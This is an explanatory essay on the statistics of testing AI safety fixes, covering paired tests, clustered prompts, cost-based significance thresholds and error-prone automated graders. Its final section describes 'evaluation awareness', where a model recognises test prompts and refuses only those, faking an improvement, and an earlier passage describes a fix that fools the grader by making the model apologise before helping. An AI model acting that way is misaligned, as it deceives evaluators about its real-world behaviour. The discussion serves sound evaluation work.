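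The test for this kind of data is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the prompts on which the two versions disagree, so the total number of prompts doesn't affect the result. If the fix made no difference to the overall rate, each of these prompts is equally likely to favour either version. Suppose the fix turns nine harmful answers into refusals and two refusals into harmful answers. The chance of getting at least nine heads in 11 coin tosses is about 3%, so the fall in harmful answers is significant.

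Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adapted the test to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it less accurate. They derive a formula for its power, which can be rearranged to give the number of prompts needed for 80% power at a one-sided 5% level:

n = 2.486² × f / d²,

where d is the true change in the rate and f is the share of prompts on which the versions disagree.

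In the running example, d is 0.5 percentage points. If the fix removes half of the harmful answers and causes no new ones, f is also 0.5%, and the developer needs about 1,240 prompts, a third as many as with independent samples. If the fix removes harmful answers on 0.75% of prompts but causes new ones on 0.25%, f is 1% and the number doubles to about 2,470. If harmful answers occur at random, so that one version's failure on a prompt doesn't help predict the other's, f is about 1.5% and pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed.

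A test of 520 prompts is too small even with pairing. Even if the fix causes no new failures, the two versions will disagree on only two or three prompts on average. The exact test needs at least five disagreements to reach significance, which would happen only about 12% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues had much more data, with up to 25,282 questions per model on subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy mostly between 30% and 60%. Re-running an unchanged model, or moving it to different hardware or software, changed the verdict on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. Their tests correctly showed no significant loss of accuracy in any of these cases. When they stored some of a smaller model's intermediate results at lower numerical precision, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and the fall was significant under all three of their methods for combining the question sets. A common rule of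 thumb that ignores losses below two points would have missed it.

Their evidence for a smaller loss, 0.29 points in a larger model, is weaker. The loss was significant under two of the three methods (p = 0.025 and 0.046) but not the third (p = 0.076). They flag a model if its loss is significant under any one method, which allows more than 5% false positives. Their results show that pairing can detect small changes in common behaviour, but not that it would do so for harmful answers that appear once in a hundred prompts.

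They also suggest removing questions that are unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times, with a little added randomness, on a set of 12,032 questions, and the verdict never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions would have kept 86% to 89% of the changes seen in two real comparisons. The same method could reduce the testing needed to measure whether a fix reduced known failures, but it is risky when the developer is looking for damage caused by the fix. A new failure would be most surprising on prompts that the old model always refuses, and removing those prompts would hide it.

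### Asking the same question several times

Collecting several answers to each question also makes the estimate more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, shows that averaging K answers per question divides the variance from randomness in the model's answers by K but leaves the variance from the choice of questions unchanged.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. More answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. Once the answers contribute much less variance than the questions, the developer gains more by adding questions.

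For a rare harm, the benefit of sampling several answers to each prompt depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of a harmful answer, ten answers to each of 520 prompts give as much information as one answer to each of 5,200 prompts. If the model always fails on the same five prompts and never on the others, the extra answers add nothing. Real models are likely to fall between these extremes, so the developer has to measure how similar repeated answers to the same prompt are.

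Developers also need to report whether they are counting prompts or answers. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 stated that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt. Readers can use the published figures to calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response, but they can't calculate what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The share of harmful answers matters more to a user who asks once.

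Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove random variation, unless people will use the model at that setting. The lower temperature changes the behaviour under test and can make the scores vary more. On a true-or-false question, a model that is right 60% of the time will always be right at temperature 0, and one that is right 40% of the time will always be wrong. In one example with such questions, this tripled the smallest variance that the tester could achieve.

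### Correcting for similar prompts

Statisticians measure how much information a test loses when its prompts share templates with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. This correlation is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if prompts from the same template always give the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

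Suppose the 520 prompts come from 52 templates, with ten prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 within each template. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 unrelated ones. To detect the halving with prompts like these, the developer would need about 7,000 per model instead of 3,679. A clean run is also less reassuring, because a model with a 0.1% harm rate would have about a 70% chance of giving no harmful answers, up from 59% with unrelated prompts.

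The correction can be much larger in practice. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that treated the questions as unrelated. Ignoring the groups would be like claiming nine times as much data. On another reading test, the correction was only 10%, so a tester can't assume that one test's design effect applies to another.

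Repeated answers to one prompt also form a group, so the same formula applies. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI tools that edit program code, each task had 13 repeats. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the measure, and at 12.4 the 13 repeats gave barely more information than one.

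*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes tests of whether retraining changes a model's behaviour. Two of the tests use 30 questions, each in six wordings. Kaplan treats these as 30 independent units, not 180, and calculates the uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their wordings. Before measuring any change, Kaplan also compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. Most of the noise came from the model's answers and not from the language model that graded them, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

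### Using stronger attacks

The developer can also use prompts that draw out the failure more often. If these prompts raise the unfixed model's failure rate from 1% to 8%, and the fix still halves it, 433 prompts per model are enough. The result then applies only to prompts of that kind, because a fix might halve the success of skilled attacks but have little effect on ordinary requests, or the other way round.

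A high success rate alone does not make an attack useful for telling safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would draw harm from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the result favours the model being acceptable by 9 to 1. About 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful response would give the same evidence if unsafe models produced harm on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would favour the model being acceptable by only 1.5 to 1. These rates are invented. To measure the campaign's real success rates, a tester would have to try it on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. A campaign in which an expert adapts each prompt to the previous answer also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it contains.

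### Reporting that a test found no difference

A test that finds no significant change is informative only if readers know what change it could have detected. The usual measure is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change the test would detect with a stated probability (its power), commonly 80%.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models as agents that could act through software tools, for instance by looking up patient records. They compared runs with and without a safeguard that blocked forbidden actions, to see whether it also made the models less likely to attempt them. The share of runs with a forbidden attempt differed by at most 4.5 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

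With about 252 runs per group, they could detect a deterrent effect of 10 to 13 points with 80% power, and they state that they cannot rule out a smaller one. The safeguard did reduce leaks of personal data in all six models, by 6 to 31 points under the standard instructions.

Even their stated limit is somewhat optimistic, because each group contained three repeats of each set-up and, as Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge, their test ignored the similarity between repeats. If the repeats had always agreed, each group would have been worth only 84 independent runs, and the minimum detectable effect would have been about 20 points. More repeats would have been cheap, since the whole experiment of about 17,500 runs cost roughly $120 in fees. More varied situations would have provided more information, but someone would have had to write them.

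A test with 80% power to detect a 12-point effect will still miss an effect of that size one time in five, so failing to detect a change does not by itself rule out one that large. The confidence interval shows which changes are consistent with the result, so a developer should report it along with the minimum detectable effect. To support a claim that nothing important changed, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test, like those used for generic drugs.

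Identical totals can hide changes in behaviour. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested whether a warning helped AI agents recover from faulty data. For one type of fault, one model completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without the warning, but it completed nine tasks only with the warning and nine others only without it. The paper reports that the test could reliably detect only an overall effect of about 23 points or more.

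In the running example, 5 harmful answers without the fix and 3 with it give a 95% interval for the change in the harmful-answer rate that runs from a rise of about 0.7 percentage points to a fall of about 1.4. If the unfixed model's true rate is 1%, even a fix that stopped every harmful answer would produce a significant result only about 59% of the time under the coin-toss test. A test of 520 prompts therefore has no minimum detectable effect at 80% power, because no improvement is large enough to detect that reliably. A developer who reports "no significant difference" should include this limitation.

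## How should the costs of the two errors set the threshold?

A developer who uses the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power accepts a 20% risk of missing a working fix, four times the risk of crediting a useless one. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm each error would do. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about who should make that judgement.

### Can an evaluator leave the costs to someone else?

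Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. The claim that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Choosing a significance level expresses this judgement as a number. If Rudner is right, an evaluator who writes "the fix worked" has already judged how bad a mistake would be, even if they used the 5% level only because it was the software's default.

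Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be strong enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but too weak for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. No single verdict suits both, even one based on the doctor's stricter standard. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report how probable the hypothesis is and let each user decide.

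The same test of a safety fix can inform two different decisions, and each needs its own threshold for concluding that the fix works. If the developer will release the model anyway and is only deciding whether to include the fix, the threshold should be lenient, because including a useless fix wastes some effort and gives false reassurance, while leaving out a working one allows harm that it would have prevented. If the developer will release the model only if the fix works, the threshold should be strict, because accepting a useless fix puts a dangerous model into use, while missing a working one delays a useful product. An evaluator therefore needs to know which decision the test will inform before choosing a threshold.

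Rudner had already answered the proposal that scientists report only probabilities. He said that a scientist who reports a probability accepts the hypothesis that it is correct, and so still judges that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey denied that scientists have to accept even hypotheses of that kind, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also conceded that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for people who advise policy makers.

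Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), raised a different difficulty for Jeffrey. The philosopher Carl Hempel had used "inductive risk" to mean the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists also take such risks earlier, when they choose methods and classify data. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats and looked for liver tumours. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts, and the seven pathologists had to settle their disagreements by majority vote.

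A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless risks making dioxin look safer than it is, and one who calls them all cancerous risks causing unnecessary regulation. Someone who sees only the final count cannot revisit that choice. Douglas also points out that people treat scientists' claims as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their errors.

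Graders of model outputs face the same problem with answers that help only partly with a dangerous request. Suppose a developer tests a model on 3,679 prompts before and after a safety fix. The original model gives 30 clearly harmful answers and 7 borderline ones, while the fixed model gives 12 clearly harmful answers and 20 borderline ones. If the grader counts only the clearly harmful answers, the fall from 30 to 12 is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.004. If the grader also counts the borderline answers, the fall is from 37 to 32, with a p-value of about 0.3. An evaluator who reports both counts shows the decision-maker how much the verdict depends on the grading rule.

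Hiding which version produced each answer only partly helps. Douglas notes that blinding makes a pathologist's tendency to judge borderline cases one way harmless if those cases are spread evenly across the groups. In the dioxin study, most borderline cases came from the rats on higher doses, whose slides also showed liver damage that revealed the dose. The model with the safety fix may likewise have a recognisable style of refusal, and it produces most of the borderline answers in the example above.

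### Finding the threshold with the lowest expected cost

Once someone has stated the costs, arithmetic gives the threshold. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the fix works. Let C_FP be the cost of crediting a useless fix and C_FN the cost of missing a working one. With a significance level of α and a probability β of missing a real effect, the expected cost of error is

(1 − π) × α × C_FP + π × β × C_FN.

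Only the relative size of the two terms affects the choice of threshold. Dividing by π × C_FN leaves Kα + β, where

K = [(1 − π) × C_FP] / [π × C_FN].

K is the cost of a false positive times the share of fixes that don't work, divided by the cost of a false negative times the share that do. If half of all fixes work and the two errors cost the same, K is 1.

A stricter threshold reduces α and increases β. The expected cost is lowest when a result exactly on the threshold is K times as likely from a working fix as from a useless one. Under the normal approximation, if D is the true fall in the harm rate measured in standard errors, the measured fall has to reach

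z = D/2 + (ln K)/D

standard errors before the developer credits the fix. In the running example, where the fix may cut harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, D is 2.486 with 3,679 prompts per model. The table gives α first and β second.

| Prompts per model | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 98% / 0.2% | 32% / 32% | 0.2% / 98% |
| 3,679 | 38% / 1.5% | 11% / 11% | 1.5% / 38% |
| 14,716 | 2.2% / 0.2% | 0.6% / 0.6% | 0.2% / 2.2% |

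Changing the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other, but more data can lower both. With K at 1, both error rates fall from 32% to 11% and then to 0.6% as the test grows. A test of 520 prompts is so weak that the best policy almost ignores the results when K is 10 or 0.1. The developer nearly always rejects the fix at 10 and nearly always credits it at 0.1.

Douglas makes the same point about animal studies, where larger samples are often too expensive. She puts the cost of a two-year cancer study of 200 rats at roughly $3 million. Developers can often add prompts far more cheaply, so they have less excuse for accepting a poor trade-off between the two errors.

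Using the conventional 5% level regardless of costs can raise the expected cost of error well above its minimum. With 3,679 prompts, the increase is about 17% if K is 1 and a third if K is 10. If K is 0.1, the expected cost is nearly four times the minimum, because the test misses a fifth of the working fixes to avoid false positives, which are the less serious error in this case.

*Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* (Mudge, Baker and colleagues, 2012) proposes choosing the level this way in every field. Mudge and colleagues re-analysed a study of tadpoles in eight naturally fishless lakes and three lakes cleared of trout three years earlier. The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.14, so the original study reported no significant effect. But with so few lakes, a test at the 5% level had a 49% chance of missing even a large difference.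 If the two errors are equally serious, the best level for detecting a difference that large is 19%, which makes the result significant. Mudge and colleagues add that three lakes are too few for any strong conclusion.

Costs alone can also change a verdict. In another of their examples, crop yields on three types of soil differed with a p-value of 0.025. The best significance level was 0.007 if a false positive cost four times as much as a false negative, 0.014 if they cost the same, and 0.028 if a false positive cost a quarter as much, so the difference was significant only in the last case.

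The calculation also needs an effect size, the smallest improvement that the developer would regret missing. If that improvement is a reduction of a quarter instead of a half, the best level with 3,679 prompts and K at 1 rises from 11% to 28%, because the test is worse at detecting the smaller change.

### How often do fixes work?

The significance level is not the probability that a significant result is wrong. That probability also depends on how many of the tested fixes work and on the power of the test. Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, give a formula for it, which implies that the probability that a significant result is right is

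π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α].

Suppose one fix in five works, and the developer tests 100 fixes at the 5% level with 520 prompts per model. At the 22.6% power Kaur calculated, the tests would detect 4 or 5 of the 20 working fixes and give false positives for 4 of the 80 useless ones. Only about 53% of the significant results would be correct. At 80% power, the tests would detect 16 working fixes and still give 4 false positives, so 80% of the significant results would be correct.

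Low power also makes a negative result less informative. After a non-significant result at 22.6% power, the probability that the fix works falls only from 20% to about 17%. At 80% power it falls to 5%.

Miller and Ulrich used this reasoning to examine a dispute about whether scientists should lower the standard significance level from 5% to 0.5%. A paper with 72 authors had called for the change, and a reply with 88 signatories had opposed it. In one calculation, Miller and Ulrich assumed that a false discovery does as much harm as a true one does good, and they let researchers divide 10,000 participants among as many studies as they liked. For medium-sized effects, the 0.5% level did better if 10% of the tested effects were real, but the 5% level did better if 15% were. They found that the best level depends most on the share of tested effects that are real and next on the costs, and that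 neither side had stated the values needed to justify its recommendation.

In the running example, one in five fixes works, so K is four times the ratio of the two costs. If the two costs are equal, the best significance level with 3,679 prompts is about 3.6%, and the test misses about a quarter of the working fixes. These rates are close to the conventional 5% and 20%, so the convention is reasonable for a test of this size when most fixes fail and neither error is much worse than the other.

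A developer can estimate the success rate from its past fixes if it later re-tested them on enough data to learn which had worked. Mudge and colleagues recommend assuming even odds when there is no reliable information. That assumption makes the threshold too lenient for a developer whose fixes usually fail.

### From a loss ratio to a number of prompts

Kaur applies the same reasoning to releasing a model. The loss ratio is the loss from accepting an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly holding back an acceptable one. The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the test result from an unsafe model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the test.

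Releasing the model has a lower expected cost than delaying it when those final odds are no more than 1 divided by the loss ratio. The likelihood ratio must therefore be no more than

1 / (loss ratio × prior odds).

Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is acceptable. To justify release, the test result must be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. Kaur assumes that an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one, and calculates that this evidence would require 915 prompts without a harmful answer if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

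The required number of prompts depends much more on how rare the harm is than on the loss ratio. At an unsafe rate of 1%, raising the loss ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement by about half, from 915 prompts to 1,372. Making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the requirement by ten. Two people who disagree greatly about the loss ratio may therefore want tests of fairly similar size.

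Kaur's figures apply only if the model gives no harmful answers, which is rare even for an acceptable model. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% has only about a 1% chance of answering 915 prompts without a failure. Each harmful answer cancels the evidence from about 138 safe ones, so the developer would need about 3,000 prompts on average for such a model to meet the regulator's standard. A regulator who required 915 safe answers in a row would block nearly every model that the same calculation treats as acceptable.

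### What drug approval offers as a precedent

Economists have worked out how a regulator could vary the significance level with the stakes. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, note that clinical trials generally use the same one-sided level of 2.5%. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the trial design that minimises the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. They weighted the two errors using a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States.

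An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, put the best significance level for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%. The paper describes the disease as terminal with no existing therapies, so rejecting a drug that works would deny patients their only treatment. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual 2.5% was too lenient. Chaudhuri and colleagues took patients' preferences into account for heart failure devices and found a best level of 3.2%, slightly above the standard, in a hypothetical trial with 600 patients in each group.

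A level of 27.9% would let more than a quarter of useless drugs pass the test. Applied to the running example with 3,679 prompts, a level of 2.5% would be best if a false positive were about six times as bad as a false negative, after weighting by the prior. A level of 27.9% would be best if a false negative were about five times as bad as a false positive.

The closest parallel in AI is a fix with few side effects for a dangerous model that is already in use and has no other remedy. A lenient threshold makes sense there too.

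The method used in the drug studies is easier to apply to AI models than the numbers are. Health economists have national statistics on death and illness, but nobody has comparable figures for the harm done by a deceptive or dangerous answer. A seriously ill patient also suffers much of the harm from both errors, whereas a developer gains from releasing a model that may harm strangers. The drug studies also calculate what a regulator could do, but they don't show that varying the threshold has improved approvals.

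### The alternatives to minimising cost

Mudge and colleagues list three arguments for a fixed significance level, which are that it is consistent, avoids value judgements and is easy to use. They accept only the third. At a fixed level, the size of difference that counts as significant depends on the amount of data, so someone who wants a particular verdict can choose a sample size that favours it.

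In the running example, with 520 or 3,679 prompts, a 5% level is best if a false positive is about three times as bad as a false negative, after weighting by the prior. With 14,716 prompts, it is best only if a false negative is about 65 times as bad as a false positive. A developer who quadrupled the test from 3,679 prompts and kept the 5% level would unintentionally switch from treating false positives as the worse error to treating false negatives as worse.

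A fixed threshold still has the advantage that everyone knows it in advance, so a developer cannot adjust it to rescue a disappointing result. Mudge and colleagues do not consider this advantage. Douglas does not dispute that such conventions have worked reasonably well.

The case for precaution rests on harms so severe that averaging good and bad outcomes seems a poor guide. Rudner wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. When a mistake could be irreversible and nobody can defend an estimate of its probability, a developer has a reason to guard against the worst case.

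The statistician Abraham Wald made this idea exact with the minimax rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst expected loss is smallest. Applying it requires no prior probabilities. Jeffrey objected that following the rule means acting as if nature were an opponent who always chooses the most harmful conditions. He thought it too cautious for general use. He conceded that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when.

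Minimax is sometimes more lenient than minimising the expected cost. Suppose a false positive costs ten times as much as a false negative, and the developer has 3,679 prompts per model. Minimax makes the two expected losses equal, which gives a significance level of about 2.8%. If only one fix in five works, minimising the expected cost gives a level of about 0.3%. The minimax level is higher because it doesn't take into account how few fixes work.

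Anyone setting a precautionary threshold also has to specify which harm to avoid, because a strict standard for approving updates can keep a dangerous model in use when the update is a safety fix.

Jeffrey's policy of reporting results without a verdict suits an outside evaluator whose results will reach several decision-makers. A company running a public chatbot and a laboratory with ten trained users can weigh the two errors differently when they use the same figures. The policy is less useful when the evaluator and the decision-maker work for the same developer, because someone there still has to choose a threshold.

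### When the costs are unknown, disputed or chosen to suit

Nobody knows the exact cost of either error, but a developer may not need it to decide whether to credit a fix. Suppose a test of 3,679 prompts per model finds 37 harmful answers without the fix and 20 with it. If the fix did nothing, each of these 57 answers was equally likely to come from either version. If it halved the rate, each had about a two-in-three chance of coming from the unfixed version. The observed split is about 13 times as likely if the fix halved the rate as if it did nothing. If one fix in five works, the odds were four to one against this fix before the test and are about three to one in its favour after it. The developer should therefore credit the fix unless a false positive is more than about three times as costly as a false negative.

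The smaller test found 5 harmful answers out of 520 without the fix and 3 with it, which gives a ratio of only 1.25. This evidence barely favours either conclusion, so the decision depends almost entirely on the prior and the costs of the two errors.

The same ratio shows whether a dispute about costs matters. A developer whose K is 0.5 and a critic whose K is 10 would both credit the fix after the larger test, but they would disagree after the smaller one. They may settle that disagreement faster by collecting more data than by arguing about values. The evaluator can report the ratio without choosing K, which is a practical version of Jeffrey's proposal. But the ratio depends on the size of improvement being tested. If the question is whether the fix removed a quarter of the harmful answers, the larger test gives a ratio of about 6 instead of 13.

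A stronger objection is that developers can manipulate several of the inputs. A developer that is 90% confident in its fix and treats the two errors as equally costly gets a K of one-ninth. With 3,679 prompts, the best significance level is then 36%, so the developer can credit the fix on very weak evidence. The developer can also relax the threshold by claiming that a small improvement would be worth detecting. Miller and Ulrich acknowledge that researchers can usually estimate the payoffs only "rather subjectively", which makes a self-serving estimate hard to refute.

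Mudge and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could agree on a loss ratio, meaning how much worse one error is than the other, but would treat the errors as equally serious unless there is a strong reason not to. That default is not neutral when a false positive would expose the public to a dangerous model and a false negative would only delay a product. The people exposed to the harm, or a regulator acting for them, have a better claim than the developer to set the loss ratio.

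A developer that fixes the costs, the prior and the effect size in advance can still choose favourable values, as it can with the margin of a non-inferiority test. Publishing these choices makes them easier to challenge. If a developer states its significance level, the number of prompts and the smallest improvement it wanted to detect, a critic can work out the K for which that level would be best. In the running example with 3,679 prompts, a 38% level makes sense only if missing a working fix is about ten times as costly as crediting a useless one, after weighting by the prior.

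## Can the test itself create a false improvement or hide a real one?

A test can do both, even with many prompts. Larger samples reduce random error, including the extra error that comes from similar prompts, but not systematic error, which pushes the result in the same direction every time. Suppose the grader tends to miss harmful answers that begin with an apology. A fix that teaches the model to apologise before it helps will then appear to reduce harm, and a larger test will make the developer more confident in the mistake. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can produce the same false improvement, and so can test prompts that differ from real requests.

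### How a grader's mistakes change the measured rate

Sensitivity and specificity apply to graders as they do to diagnostic software: here they are the shares of harmful answers flagged and of harmless answers passed. The measured harm rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. When the true harm rate is 1%, the grader correctly flags 0.90% of all answers and wrongly flags another 1.98%, so the measured rate is 2.88%. If a fix halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls to 2.44%, a drop of only about 15%.

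The developer would need about 16,500 prompts per model to detect this fall with 80% power, compared with 3,679 if the grader were perfect. With the imperfect grader, 3,679 prompts would give only about 32% power. False alarms cause most of the increase in prompts needed, because nearly all the answers are harmless. If the grader caught every harmful answer but its specificity stayed at 98%, the test would still need about 13,700 prompts per model. If it raised no false alarms but still missed one harmful answer in ten, about 4,100 would be enough.

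These figures assume the grader is equally accurate on both versions of the model. In that case, the measured change is too small but in the right direction. A fix that changes the style of the answers can also change the grader's accuracy, and the measured change can then be in the wrong direction.

| What the fix does | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the harm, with no effect on the grader | 1% to 0.5% | 2.88% to 2.44% |
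| Leaves the harm unchanged, but lowers the grader's sensitivity from 90% to 60% | 1% to 1% | 2.88% to 2.58% |
| Halves the harm, but lowers the grader's specificity from 98% to 97.5% | 1% to 0.5% | 2.88% to 2.94% |

If a fix only makes harmful answers harder for the grader to spot, a larger test is more likely to give a false positive. At the usual 5% significance level, the developer would wrongly conclude that the fix worked about 9% of the time with 520 prompts per model, 20% with 3,679 and 51% with 16,500. A small increase in grader errors can also hide a real improvement. If the fixed model explains its refusals at length and the grader wrongly flags an extra one in 200 of them as harmful, a real halving of the harmful-answer rate looks like a slight rise.

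### Do graders stay accurate when the answers change?

Researchers usually check a grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether four safety graders stay accurate on answers from different models and on answers to prompts designed to overcome refusals. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

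The answers in this study were unusually difficult to grade. The researchers collected human labels only for answers that another automated grader had already flagged, and people judged 1,437 of those 6,642 answers to be harmful, so most of the flags were false alarms. Graders would probably do much better on plain refusals, but a developer who counts flagged answers is relying on the kind of answers in this study.

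Tone alone can affect a grader's judgement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found that adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. Safety training often makes a model more apologetic, so a fix could plausibly alter its own score this way. To check for this, a developer could follow *Know Thy Judge* (2025), which re-tested four safety graders on answers in different styles and measured how their rates of missed harm and false alarms changed.

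The same problem can arise when a fixed rule replaces the language model. Some rules search an answer for a set pattern of words, and *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns that when the form of the answers shifts, the result depends on what the pattern can match rather than on the model's behaviour. If the rule recognises a refusal by the words "I can't help with that", a fix that teaches the model to refuse in different words will seem to have made it less safe.

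Changing the grader or its settings between tests can also create a false improvement or hide a real one. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same stored answers several times, changing the grading model and whether a score exactly on the cut-off counted as bad. The share of answers graded "misaligned" ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. The baseline and the fixed model therefore need the same grader with the same settings.

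Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an Anthropic safety report, objects that the graders were mostly from the same model family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Correcting for the grader

If the developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

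true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, a measured rate of 2.88% gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The developer has to estimate the grader's accuracy from answers that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in this estimate. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, even with a fairly poor grader.

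An interval that wide is useless for a harm rate near 1%. Under their formula, if people label 200 harmless answers and the grader passes 98% of them, uncertainty about specificity alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, more than the rate itself. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 25,000 labelled harmless answers. Having people grade the whole test would take less labelling, because it needs only 3,679 answers per model when the grading is perfect.

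The developer can avoid most of this labelling by assuming the grader is equally accurate on both versions. Errors in the estimated specificity then cancel, and the corrected change is the measured change divided by 0.88. But the assumption fails if the fix changes the model's style. In the example where the useless fix lowered the grader's sensitivity, dividing by 0.88 would increase the false improvement from 0.30 to 0.34 points.

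Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind. He compared two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but two language-model graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind Qwen. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so each result looked like clear evidence that Qwen was more accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of the grader's accuracy made the errors worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind.

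The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero when a grader does no better than guessing, was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma but 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly found that Gemma was ahead, but put its lead at 13 to 15 points, about three times the true figure. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's accuracy on each model, along with the difference in accuracy and its confidence interval, and making a weaker claim when that difference is large.

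A safety fix will usually change a model's answers less than switching to another company's model would, so Fiedler's errors are probably larger than those a typical developer would face. But the improvement the developer wants to measure may also be much smaller than 4.8 points. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost exactly tied and the graders were more accurate, both graders still put Gemma about four points behind.

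When harm is rare, a practical compromise is to have the grader screen every answer and people check the ones it flags. With about 4,100 prompts per model, people would read only about 220 flagged answers. If they labelled these perfectly, the false alarms would disappear and the test would regain its 80% power. But they would not see the harmful answers that the grader missed. If the fix changed the model's style so that the grader caught 60% of harmful answers instead of 90%, the confirmed rate of harm would fall from 0.90% to 0.60% with no real improvement. The developer therefore also needs to measure how often the grader catches harmful answers written in the fixed model's style.

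### Models that recognise a test

Even with perfect grading, a test can mislead if the model behaves differently during tests. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Suppose a fix leaves behaviour in real use unchanged but teaches the model to recognise half of the test prompts, and the model always refuses those. The measured harm rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%, just as it would if the fix had halved the harm rate in real use.

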